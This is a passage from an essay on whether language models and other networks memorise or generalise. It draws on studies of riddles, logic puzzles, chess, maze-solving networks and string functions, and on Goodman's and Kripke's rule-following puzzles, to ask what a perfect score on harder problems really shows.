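Researchers cannot easily give a finished language model random rewards, so they look for signs of memory in its answers, such as the ability to recite. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested how closely nine models could complete the text of well-known riddles. All nine completed "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word. Models that recited more riddles also tended to solve more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. *The Riddle Riddle* interprets this as a sign of retrieval rather than reasoning, but better models might also be better at both reciting and solving riddles.

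Another approach is to change a problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and gives an example in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent answer is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

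If Zoey's statement is changed to "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight", Oliver's statement by itself still implies that Zoey is a knave. Her new statement must therefore be false, so Oliver is a knave too. A model that has stored the old answer will get Oliver wrong.

The memorisation score combines two numbers. Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. The score is

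$$\text{memorisation score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency ratio}).$$

If a model solves all 100 training puzzles and still solves 70 after the change, its accuracy is 1.0, its consistency ratio is 0.7, and its score is 1.0 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3. It could solve 30 per cent of the puzzles only in their original form. A low score is evidence against memorisation only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

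The score can be above zero without any memorisation. A model that solves any puzzle with a probability of 0.8, whether or not it has seen it, would have an accuracy of 0.8, a consistency ratio of 0.8 and a score of 0.16. It therefore helps to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones, as Xie, Huang and colleagues did. The trained models generally had higher scores on the training puzzles, and this difference is better evidence of memorisation than either score alone. Some changes to the puzzles also test more than memory. When the researchers made knights the liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, perhaps because the models kept using the usual meaning of "knight".

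### Memorising and learning at the same time

Memorisation and generalisation are not alternatives, because a model can improve at both together. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that as training continued, their models memorised more of the training puzzles and also solved more unseen ones. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped the models solve puzzles with other numbers.

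They also trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it the answers but no reasoning steps. It then solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Luck can't explain the result, because guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts. Nor can a table of answers, because there are about 10²⁴ such puzzles. The result could have come from a partial method or from good use of fragments.

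In another experiment, Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles even though every answer it was trained on misidentified at least one person. It cannot have improved by repeating those answers, but most of them probably identified some people correctly, and the model could have learned from that. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all of its training answers were wrong.

The training method affects the balance between memorisation and generalisation. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which were harder than any in training, rose from 1 to 67 per cent. They also compared reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate its own correct answers. Imitation quickly raised the memorisation score but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly.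 Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, while the memorisation score changed little and sometimes fell. They summarise this as "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes", where SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the imitation training. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one small model and one kind of puzzle, especially as the imitation run used only the shortest correct answers.

A model may also rely on memory more for some problems than for others. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored the written reasoning of language models for signs of memorisation. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones on ordinary tasks (0.392 against 0.356), but a lower average on unusual tasks (0.443 against 0.468). The differences are small, but they suggest that recall can help on ordinary tasks and hurt on unusual ones.

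### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Databases record millions of chess games, so researchers can estimate how familiar a position is to a language model without seeing its training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave language models 500 positions of each of three kinds and asked for the best move. Familiar positions had occurred in at least 1,000 recorded games between strong players. Intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and were not in the database. For unfamiliar positions, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

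The quality of the moves fell as positions became less familiar, but random positions may simply be harder to play well. Illegal moves are more telling, since the rules are the same in every position. These are the percentages of answers that were not legal moves:

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
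| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 looks competent in well-known openings but breaks the rules in two-thirds of the random positions. Anyone who tested it only on openings would overestimate what it had learned.

Checks also explain part of the increase. The player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones, and most of the illegal moves in unfamiliar positions failed to get out of check, as the rules require. When Pleiss and colleagues left out positions with a check, illegal moves were still more common in unfamiliar positions than in intermediate ones, but by a smaller margin. The study also had no human players for comparison.

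Pleiss and colleagues suspect that written reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they know, because each extra word brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since more reasoning cut GPT-5's illegal moves in the unfamiliar positions from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent. The model could hardly have retrieved answers for boards that a program had just filled at random.

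A much smaller network did better at following the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model on about half a billion positions, each paired with the move a strong chess program rated best. They excluded from the training data all positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Every move the model chose was legal on ordinary test positions, and 97.2 per cent were legal on boards with the extra pieces.

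The researchers then filled boards with up to fifteen white knights and four white rooks. The model's moves were still legal 90.2 per cent of the time, though these boards were easier in one respect because Black had only a king and could not give check. But the model found the best move on only 2 per cent of them, compared with 56.3 per cent of ordinary test positions. Most of its ability to choose good moves did not carry over to these boards, although its knowledge of how pieces move did.

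### Turning memorisation up

These studies compare different problems, or the same model at different stages of training, so more than memorisation changes at once. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tried to vary memorisation and nothing else. Language models normally train on a loss that penalises them for giving a low probability to the next word of a text. Zhang and Emami added a second loss, calculated after exaggerating the differences between the model's probabilities. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

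$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{ordinary loss} + \alpha \times \text{sharpened loss}.$$

The sharpened loss strengthens predictions the model is already fairly confident in, and its effect builds up most on text the model sees repeatedly. For each of five benchmarks, the researchers put 50 questions and their answers into the training data and kept 950 out. They trained six models at several settings of α, leaving everything else the same.

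Accuracy on the 50 questions in the training data rose with α in all thirty combinations of model and benchmark. Over the full range of α, it rose by between about 3 and 38 percentage points, and larger models generally gained more. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. For example, the smallest model went from 43.6 to 43.1 per cent on a set of science questions.

The lowest setting still leaves whatever memorisation ordinary training produces, so the experiment cannot show how a model with no memorisation would perform. Although steady scores of around 43 per cent do not suggest that the model had mastered anything, they do show that a model can memorise many more of its training questions without losing its ability on new ones. Together with the knights and knaves results, where memorising and generalising both increased, this makes it hard to treat the two as opposites. Some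 networks even memorise their training examples first and generalise only much later.

A policy that has memorised its training problems may therefore still have learned the general principle. A pupil who multiplies on paper, for example, uses a general method but relies on one-digit products learned by heart. A policy may also use a general method on some problems while copying or joining fragments on others, and a perfect score does not show which it did on a given problem.

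## What makes a test set harder, and what that rules out

The third premise is that no rule narrower than the general principle solves the harder problems. In the game of rooms, a policy that heads north-east whenever a door allows it would soon fail on a hundred-room floor. But a policy that follows the right-hand wall from room to room always finds the exit on a floor of any size, as long as the floor contains no ring of rooms. On a floor with a ring, it may circle forever. Larger floors would reveal this weakness only if they also contained rings.

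Wall-following is a rival rule, meaning one that differs from the intended principle but would have earned the same test score. Whether a harder test rules out a rival depends on what makes the test harder.

### Four senses of "harder"

The simplest way to make a test set harder is to use larger problems. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits and tested them on strings of 40 and 44. At each position, the network had to output 1 if the number of ones so far was odd and 0 if it was even, so 1001 becomes 1110. They also trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested them on mazes of 13 by 13. The networks were recurrent, so they applied the same block of computation repeatedly and could run for longer on larger problems. With more repetitions than in training, the best ones solved over 90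 per cent of the longer strings and over 70 per cent of the larger mazes.

A test can also be harder because its solution takes more steps. The number of steps often grows with size, but a large maze with the exit next to the start takes fewer steps than a small winding one.

A harder problem can also mean one that fewer people solve. For a third task, Schwarzschild and colleagues used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates each puzzle as if it were a player, raising its rating when someone fails to solve it and lowering it when someone succeeds. They trained their networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 rated above that. Extra repetitions helped much less than they had on strings and mazes. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

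Finally, a problem can be hard for policies like the one under test. Kordi and colleagues graded their questions in this way with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each language model *j* an ability θ and each question *i* a difficulty β, chosen to fit the record of right and wrong answers:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves question } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

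A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73 per cent chance if its ability is one unit higher. The difficulty grade does not show why a question is hard. Most models may fail a question because it takes many steps, because it requires an obscure fact, or because the answer key is wrong.

A test set that is harder in one of these senses is often not harder in another. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reported correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 between human difficulty labels and the error rates of a population of models on two further sets. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43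 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. If a test set is hard only for people, a policy may pass it without having gone much beyond its training.

Success on hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solved 55 per cent of a set of extremely difficult Sudoku puzzles but could still fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. Kordi and colleagues found that training on the hardest questions often did not improve models' performance on easier ones and sometimes made it worse.

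In all these senses, making problems harder changes some of their properties and leaves others unchanged. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested networks that predict how physical systems such as waves develop over time, varying the scale of the system's dynamics and the complexity of its starting state separately. Changing the scale greatly increased the error, while more complex starting states often made little difference and sometimes reduced it. A tester who had varied only the starting state would have concluded that the networks generalised well.

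### A network that solved every larger maze

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) report a perfect score on much harder problems in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested DT-Net, a recurrent network that another group had trained on the 50,000 small mazes of Schwarzschild and colleagues. DT-Net receives a picture of a maze, with the start in green and the exit in red, and has to mark the shortest path between them. An answer counts as correct only if the whole path is right.

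Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99 in steps of ten. These sizes include the walls, so a 9 by 9 maze has 25 cells and a 99 by 99 maze has 2,500. DT-Net solved every maze when run for 3,000 repetitions. A second network, PI-Net, is designed instead to search for a stable final state. It did almost as well on the smaller mazes, but its accuracy declined above 59 by 59.

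DT-Net could not have stored the answers to these mazes, most of which were far larger than any it had trained on. But its success doesn't show that it had learned to solve mazes in general, because test mazes of every size shared two properties with the training mazes. The start was always at a dead end, meaning a cell with only one opening, and there were no loops, so only one path led from any cell to any other.

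Knutson and colleagues first allowed the start to be any cell. On 9 by 9 mazes, the size DT-Net had trained on, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some of the new starts were still dead ends by chance. If DT-Net solved those as before, it failed on more than 28 per cent of the others. Accuracy fell further as the number of openings at the start increased, and the mistakes were often in the start cell or next to it.

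These mazes were no larger than the training mazes and had no loops either. The share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew. A tester who kept the start at a dead end could have tested mazes of any size without discovering the problem.

The researchers then went back to mazes with dead-end starts and added loops by removing each wall with a small probability, which they call percolation. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as that probability rose above zero. More repetitions had made the large mazes solvable, but repetitions beyond 30 did not improve accuracy on mazes with loops.

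### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers suggested that it was using an old method called dead-end filling. When a maze contained a loop, the network often left the entire loop in its answer, and dead-end filling makes the same mistake. In the nine-cell maze below, a line between two cells marks an opening. The start is A and the exit is I.

```
A---B---C
    |   |
D---E   F
    |
G---H---I
```

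The method fills in any cell with only one opening, except the start and the exit, and then treats it as wall. In this maze it fills D, F and G. Filling F leaves C with only one opening, so the method fills C too. No dead ends remain, and the unfilled cells A, B, E, H and I are the path.

Each step looks only at a cell and its immediate neighbours, so the same rule works on a maze of any size. A larger maze needs more rounds because a dead-end corridor fills one cell at a time from its closed end. This suits a network that applies one local operation repeatedly, and it would explain why DT-Net needed more repetitions on larger mazes.

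Now suppose someone removes the wall between E and F. The cells B, C, F and E form a loop, and each always has at least two openings. The method fills D and G and then stops, leaving both the direct route from B to E and the detour through C and F. The remaining cells don't form a single path, so the answer is wrong. A loop anywhere in the maze has this effect, even if it is far from the route to the exit.

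Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8 per cent of the mazes. The matching wrong answers are informative, because few other methods would leave exactly the same unnecessary cells. Matches on mazes without loops mean little, because these mazes have only one correct path and any good solver would mark it.

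However, all 143,000 mazes had dead-end starts. Dead-end filling never fills the start, however many openings the start has, so it solves every loop-free maze from any starting cell. DT-Net fails on some of these mazes, so it cannot be carrying out exactly this method. It may have learned to rely on the start having a single opening, as it did in all 50,000 training mazes, but Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in which mazes it failed. They answer "Partially" to the question of whether the network had learned an algorithm.

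Dead-end filling would have passed the test on larger mazes, and DT-Net's own method did pass it. Both rules are narrower than solving mazes in general, so the third premise is false in this case.

Loops arguably change the task. In a maze without loops, the shortest path is the only path, so DT-Net was not trained to prefer shorter routes. This is a reasonable defence of dead-end filling, which is a general principle for mazes without loops. Which changes to the test are reasonable is partly a philosophical question, according to Knutson and colleagues. But the defence does not explain why moving the start also made DT-Net fail, since that leaves the task unchanged, with a single correct path.

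### Training on mazes with loops

An obvious remedy is to put loops in the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net and of IT-Net, a simpler relative of PI-Net, on 9 by 9 mazes with different amounts of percolation. They tested each copy on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation.

Increasing the training percolation from 0 to just 0.01 produced a surprising jump in overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. A 9 by 9 maze has 16 walls whose removal would create a loop, so at this setting about 15 per cent of the training mazes contained at least one loop (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Most of the test mazes also had loops, so some improvement was to be expected.

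But while the copy of DT-Net trained on mazes without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, the copies trained on mazes with loops did less well as the mazes grew. The researchers could not match these copies' answers to any known algorithm. They suggest that the loops led DT-Net to a different kind of method, which it learned only approximately.

One possible reason is that dead-end filling, a simple method that works at any size, always solves mazes without loops. In mazes with loops, the network has to compare the lengths of alternative routes. These routes are short in small mazes, so a rough comparison may be good enough in training but fail on longer routes.

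A test that varies only maze size would therefore favour the wrong network for anyone whose mazes have loops. The copy of DT-Net trained without loops would get a perfect score, while the more widely useful copies would score lower. Even networks with the same training data can differ in ways such a test does not measure. For example, IT-Net solved mazes with loops better than the other networks trained without them.

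### A method that the model abandoned

DT-Net applied a method where it did not work. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found that a language model can also have a suitable method and stop using it when problems become unfamiliar. They gave a model the code for a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked for several different inputs that would produce a given output. One of their functions replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, wrapping around from the last digit to the first. For the output 22, possible answers are 20, 31 and 42.

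The model can find such inputs in two main ways. In derivation, it works backwards from the code, reasoning that because both output digits are 2, the two input digits must differ by 2. In enumeration, it guesses complete inputs and checks them one at a time. Derivation rules out many possibilities at once, but enumeration quickly becomes impractical as strings get longer.

Pang and Wang trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 50,000 such tasks. The tasks used 18 functions, had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two answers. The model scored about 90 per cent on six functions that were not in the training data, with the other settings unchanged. It still scored above 80 per cent when tasks asked for three to six answers. It scored 6 per cent on functions whose inputs and outputs have different lengths.

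This last set also differed from training in other ways. Its functions used unfamiliar arithmetic, and Pang and Wang's printed example from it requires three answers to a nine-digit output. The researchers had deliberately arranged for the six functions in the easier test, however, to share basic operations with the training functions. The gap between 90 and 6 per cent is therefore not due to the change in length alone.

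The model's written reasoning gives a better idea of what went wrong. Another language model sorted the responses into derivation and enumeration, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of the 100 responses that Pang and Wang checked. Derivation accounted for 85 per cent of responses on the tasks most like those in training, but less than half on the three hardest test sets. In most of the failures, the model kept guessing until it reached the response length limit.

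This case illustrates another kind of rival rule, where a model derives the answer when a problem looks familiar and guesses when it doesn't. Asking for more answers made the tasks harder without making them look very different, so a model following that rule would still do well on them. The model in this case never had a perfect score, so it is not a direct counterexample to the third premise.

### Why tasks with one answer helped

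Pang and Wang improved the model by replacing half of its training tasks with functions for which every output has exactly one possible input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. On the length-changing functions, this raised the share of derivation from 48 to 92 per cent and accuracy from 6 to 25 per cent. Two repetitions of the experiment gave similar results.

The new tasks were not clearly harder, and they were less like the test, which asked for several answers. Their advantage was that they made guessing almost useless. If only one of the 100,000 possible five-digit inputs is correct, a wrong guess rules out just one of them, while working out one digit from the code rules out 90,000. When many inputs are correct, a model can sometimes earn a reward by guessing, so training does less to favour working out the answer from the code.

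Pang and Wang make this more precise by following the probability that the model will eventually succeed. If *p*₀ is this probability at the start, Δ*p*ₜ is the change brought about by the model's *t*-th word or symbol, and *R* is the final reward (1 for success and 0 for failure), then

$$R - p_0 = \sum_t \Delta p_t.$$

In this analysis, reinforcement learning strengthens each step roughly in proportion to Δ*p*, the amount the step raises the probability of a correct final answer, even though the reward depends only on that answer. Steps that eliminate many wrong inputs at once raise this probability most, so training strengthens them most. The difference between these steps and others is clearest when only one input is right.

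Adding more functions with several possible inputs did not help, so variety alone does not explain the improvement. The one-answer tasks produced a similar improvement when the main task used a different set of functions. Two other changes that penalise guessing, a shorter limit on responses and a ban on certain digits, also increased the share of derivation.

The model often chose the right method and still got the answer wrong. After the change, it used derivation on more than nine in ten of the length-changing tasks but scored only 25 per cent. A mixture with three one-answer tasks for every ordinary one increased derivation further but lowered accuracy. In a sample of 128 problems, the model trained on that mixture made execution errors, such as faulty arithmetic, on 32.8 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for the equal mixture.

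In both the maze and the string experiments, the added training problems mattered because they changed which methods earned a full reward. Loops in the mazes made dead-end filling fail, and string tasks with only one correct answer made guessing fail. The difficulty of the added problems seems to have mattered much less.

### Larger problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark of mathematics problems by Sun, Hu and colleagues, distinguishes these shifts more systematically. Each of its 40 templates generates problems that call for a particular method, and each has its own measure of complexity, such as the number of sides of a polygon or the size of a grid. The researchers divide shifts into three kinds, and they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and then tested it on each kind.

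| Kind of shift | What the test problems require | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | The same method on more complex problems | On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30 to 91 per cent at the trained levels and reached 83 per cent on harder puzzles |
| Compositional | Two methods together that the model had practised separately | Gains typically below 6 percentage points |
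| Transformative | A new method, because the practised one fails or takes far too long | Accuracy often 0 per cent |

A transformative problem need not look harder than the training problem. In one training problem, the model has to count the five-letter words that can be made from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s, which it can do by working through the cases. In the corresponding test problem, it has to count the words of length *n* when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through the cases is no longer practical, but there is a quick solution. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and the only ones that use too many copies of a letter are the three made of a single repeated letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

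Training on familiar problems sometimes made the model less flexible. On problems about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent, training reduced the model's accuracy on the transformative test from 70 per cent to 40 per cent. Exploratory gains were also uneven. In one arithmetic task, accuracy at the highest level was 3 per cent whether the model had trained on the two easiest levels or the four easiest.

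These results do not set a limit on what language models can learn, because the model was small and was trained on only 1,000 problems for each setting. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used the same three kinds of shift for programming problems and trained for much longer. On some families of problems that the original model had never solved, even in many attempts, the reward stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost perfect accuracy.

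Sun and colleagues' classification is still useful, because the usual test of easy-to-hard generalisation covers only the exploratory kind. DT-Net's larger mazes and the hundred-room floors in the game of rooms are both exploratory. A policy could score perfectly on them and still fail every compositional or transformative problem.

A policy can also get a perfect score on a harder test and still fail when the same problem comes in another form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, the task was to find the shortest time in which someone could complete a set of steps, some of which could run in parallel. For example, if chopping takes 10 minutes, boiling takes 15 and can happen at the same time, and mixing afterwards takes 5, the answer is 20 minutes. A small model that had learned to solve such problems as graphs added up all the times when the problems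 were written in ordinary language, which would give 30 here. Adding up the times gives the right answer whenever no steps overlap, so a test with a longer list of consecutive steps would not reveal the mistake.

### Rivals that break with size

Harder tests do rule out some alternatives to a general principle, because some methods get worse as problems grow. Examples are a table of stored routes and a method with a fixed number of steps, which cannot carry information across a large enough problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of up to 528 layers, which cannot repeat their computation. These networks fitted the 32-digit strings well, but the best solved only 53 per cent of the 40-digit strings.

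Large problems also make rare mistakes easier to detect. Suppose a policy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. It would solve 99 per cent of mazes with a path of 10 steps, but only 37 per cent of mazes with a path of 1,000. Its chance of solving ten of the long mazes in a row would be about 1 in 22,000. A perfect score on large mazes is therefore strong evidence against such a policy, while the same score on small mazes would be very weak evidence.

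The third premise is therefore reasonable in a weaker form, which is that a rule that succeeds less often as problems get larger is unlikely to solve all of the harder ones. DT-Net's score supports the conclusion that its method works on mazes of up to 99 by 99 that have no loops and start at a dead end. Many rules would work on those mazes, and testing on still larger mazes of the same kind would rule out few of them. Ruling out the others requires changing the properties they depend on, which can be done with small problems. Knutson and colleagues used only 100 mazes of each size because the largest took hours of computing, but 9 by 9 mazes were enough to show that DT-Net depended on where it started.

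## What it means to have learned a general principle

The third premise assumes that we know what it means to learn "the general principle". People who say that a policy has learned a rule may mean that its answers agree with the rule throughout some domain, that they would still agree if the problems changed in some stated way, or that the policy gets its answers by carrying out the rule internally.

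### Three adding machines

In the school method of addition, a pupil adds column by column and carries. Suppose three machines have to add pairs of whole numbers below 100. The first looks up each sum in a table of all 10,000 sums. The second starts from the first number and counts up by one, as many times as the second number says to. The third uses the school method, but its faulty display shows every 8 as a 0.

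| Machine | Agrees with the rule below 100 | Would still agree on longer numbers | Carries out the school method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Yes | No | No |
| Counter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column adder with a faulty display | No | No | Yes |

The only machine that uses the school method would fail the test. Similarly, Pang and Wang's language model chose the right method for strings of digits but still got most of the answers wrong.

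Which meaning matters depends on what the machine is for. The table is good enough for a shopkeeper who only adds prices below 100. A developer who expects new kinds of problem needs a machine whose answers would still agree with the principle on those problems. The internal method matters mostly as evidence, because anyone who knows how a machine works can predict its answers to sums nobody has tried.

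The conclusion of the five-premise argument is about agreement throughout a domain. The domain is usually far too large to check problem by problem, so people end up relying on one of the other two claims, even though agreement sounds like the weakest of the three.

### General rules with too small a domain

A policy can learn a rule that solves an unlimited number of unseen problems but not all the ones that matter. This is probably more common than either memorising answers or learning the general principle. Dead-end filling, for example, solves every maze without loops, however large, but fails on mazes with loops.

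A perfect score shows that whatever rule the policy follows gives the right answer on every problem in the test set. Concluding that the policy has learned the intended principle requires that the rule also give the right answer on every other problem the principle covers. Adding harder problems to the test helps only if some of them are problems that the principle covers but the rule might get wrong.

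### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general version of this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before a time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Let *t* be midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the first implies that a new emerald dug up tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

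"Grue" seems artificial because its definition contains a date. But "green" would also need a date in its definition for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" covers blue things observed before *t* and green things not observed before *t*. That speaker would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Critics reply that this symmetry is hard to maintain outside a toy example, because the speaker would also need similarly altered versions of wavelength, pigment and much of the rest of physics.

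Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) has an arithmetical example. Suppose that a pupil has only ever added numbers below 57. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the pupil's answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

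When asked for 68 + 57, a pupil who has been adding should say 125, and one who has been "quadding" should say 5. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen recalls Kripke's word "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is there.

A teacher could of course ask for 68 + 57. The answer 125 would rule out this version of quus, but not a version that departs from addition at 10,000. The same thing happens when we fit a curve to data. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, imagines measuring a quantity F(X) and finding F(1) = 2, F(3) = 6, F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18. The rule F(X) = 2X fits, and so does

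$$F(X) = 2X + c\,(X-1)(X-3)(X-4)(X-9)$$

for any number *c*, because the extra term is zero at all four measured points. At X = 5 this formula gives 10 − 32c, which can be any number at all. If someone then measures F(100) = 200, most of these rivals fail. But multiplying the extra term by (X − 100) produces a new family of rivals, just as large, that fits all five points. A harder test item always eliminates some rules and always leaves an unlimited number.

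Kripke's imagined sceptic, unlike Goodman, asks which fact makes it true that the pupil meant addition, and allows us to know everything about the pupil's mind and behaviour. The candidates that Kripke considers and rejects include past answers, the answers the pupil is disposed to give, and a machine inside the pupil that embodies addition. These correspond roughly to the three meanings of learning a rule. Dispositions seem the most promising, but nobody has any disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. A memorised instruction doesn't help either. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if the instruction was to "count like so", the same question arises about "count".

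Real machines have a mild form of this problem. An eight-bit adding circuit can hold results from 0 to 255 and then starts again from 0, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100. We could say that it adds but makes errors on large sums, or that it calculates, without error, the remainder when the sum is divided by 256. Both descriptions fit the same circuit, and the choice between them depends on what its designer wanted.

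A developer doesn't need to answer Kripke's question. How a policy would respond to a given problem is a matter of fact, whatever we say about the meaning of its rule, and the developer can find out by running the policy. But the developer still faces Goodman's question of which rule to expect the policy to follow on problems nobody has tried.

### Simplicity, built-in preferences and natural properties

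Nobody expects emeralds to turn out blue tomorrow, so there must be some reason to prefer certain rules to others that fit equally well. One suggestion is to prefer the simplest rule. Kripke did not accept this as an answer to the sceptic, since simplicity may help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but we cannot use it to say what the fact is. Preferring the simplest rule works better as advice on prediction. James Shaw, in the volume that Verheggen introduces, defends the related view that the pupil meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the pupil's correct answers.

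For a network, however, we have to judge a rule's simplicity by how easily the network can implement it. In the eight-digit circuit, the rule that starts again from 0 is easier to build than addition without limit, although most people would find the restarting rule harder to describe.

Another suggestion is that learners have their own preferences, called inductive biases. People largely share the same ones. A teacher who trusts a pupil after a few correct multiplications relies on long experience of pupils, who nearly always continue in the same way, but nobody has comparable experience of a new network.

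Some philosophers, notably David Lewis, have held that certain properties are more natural than others because they mark real divisions in the world. On this view, green is more natural than grue. This rules out grue, quus and tabair, but it doesn't help with a policy that heads for the far end of a corridor when it should be looking for a coin, because being at the end of a corridor is about as natural a property as being a coin.

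The usual replies work against rules that nobody would think of adopting, but they are much weaker against a competing rule that is simple, natural and easy to learn. An appeal to simplicity may even favour the competing rule.

### Colour or shape

These replies are less useful because a network's preferences are hard to guess. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The training had rewarded colour and shape together, so either choice was consistent with it. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

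In the earlier study, colour seemed to influence an agent's behaviour more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, and found that shape generally had more influence than colour in their mazes. A prediction of this result based on the earlier one would probably have been wrong, even though both studies trained image-reading networks with the same learning algorithm, PPO.

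The later agents were at least consistent in their choices. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They modelled the choices by giving each object a score and assuming that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the others. The training had not required the agents to rank the objects.

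Training history also mattered. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then another, and they were still attracted to features of the earlier object, even if the later object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final ranking considerably. An agent's score on its most recent task is therefore a poor guide to what it would do when objects from an earlier task are present.

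Brown and Young then built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It was accurate even for kinds of history they had not used to fit it. Preferences can therefore be predictable, at least for simple agents in small mazes, but Brown and Young needed the recorded choices of hundreds of agents to predict them, and a perfect score for one policy does not provide that information.

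### The coin at the end of the level

The rivals that policies adopt in practice are often shortcuts, meaning rules that rely on a feature which merely accompanies the right answer in the data. *InSpire* (2025), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives a statistical version. If *a* is the correct action and *v* is something irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the table, the two should be independent. A shortcut becomes available when, in the training data,

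$$p(a, v) \neq p(a)\,p(v).$$

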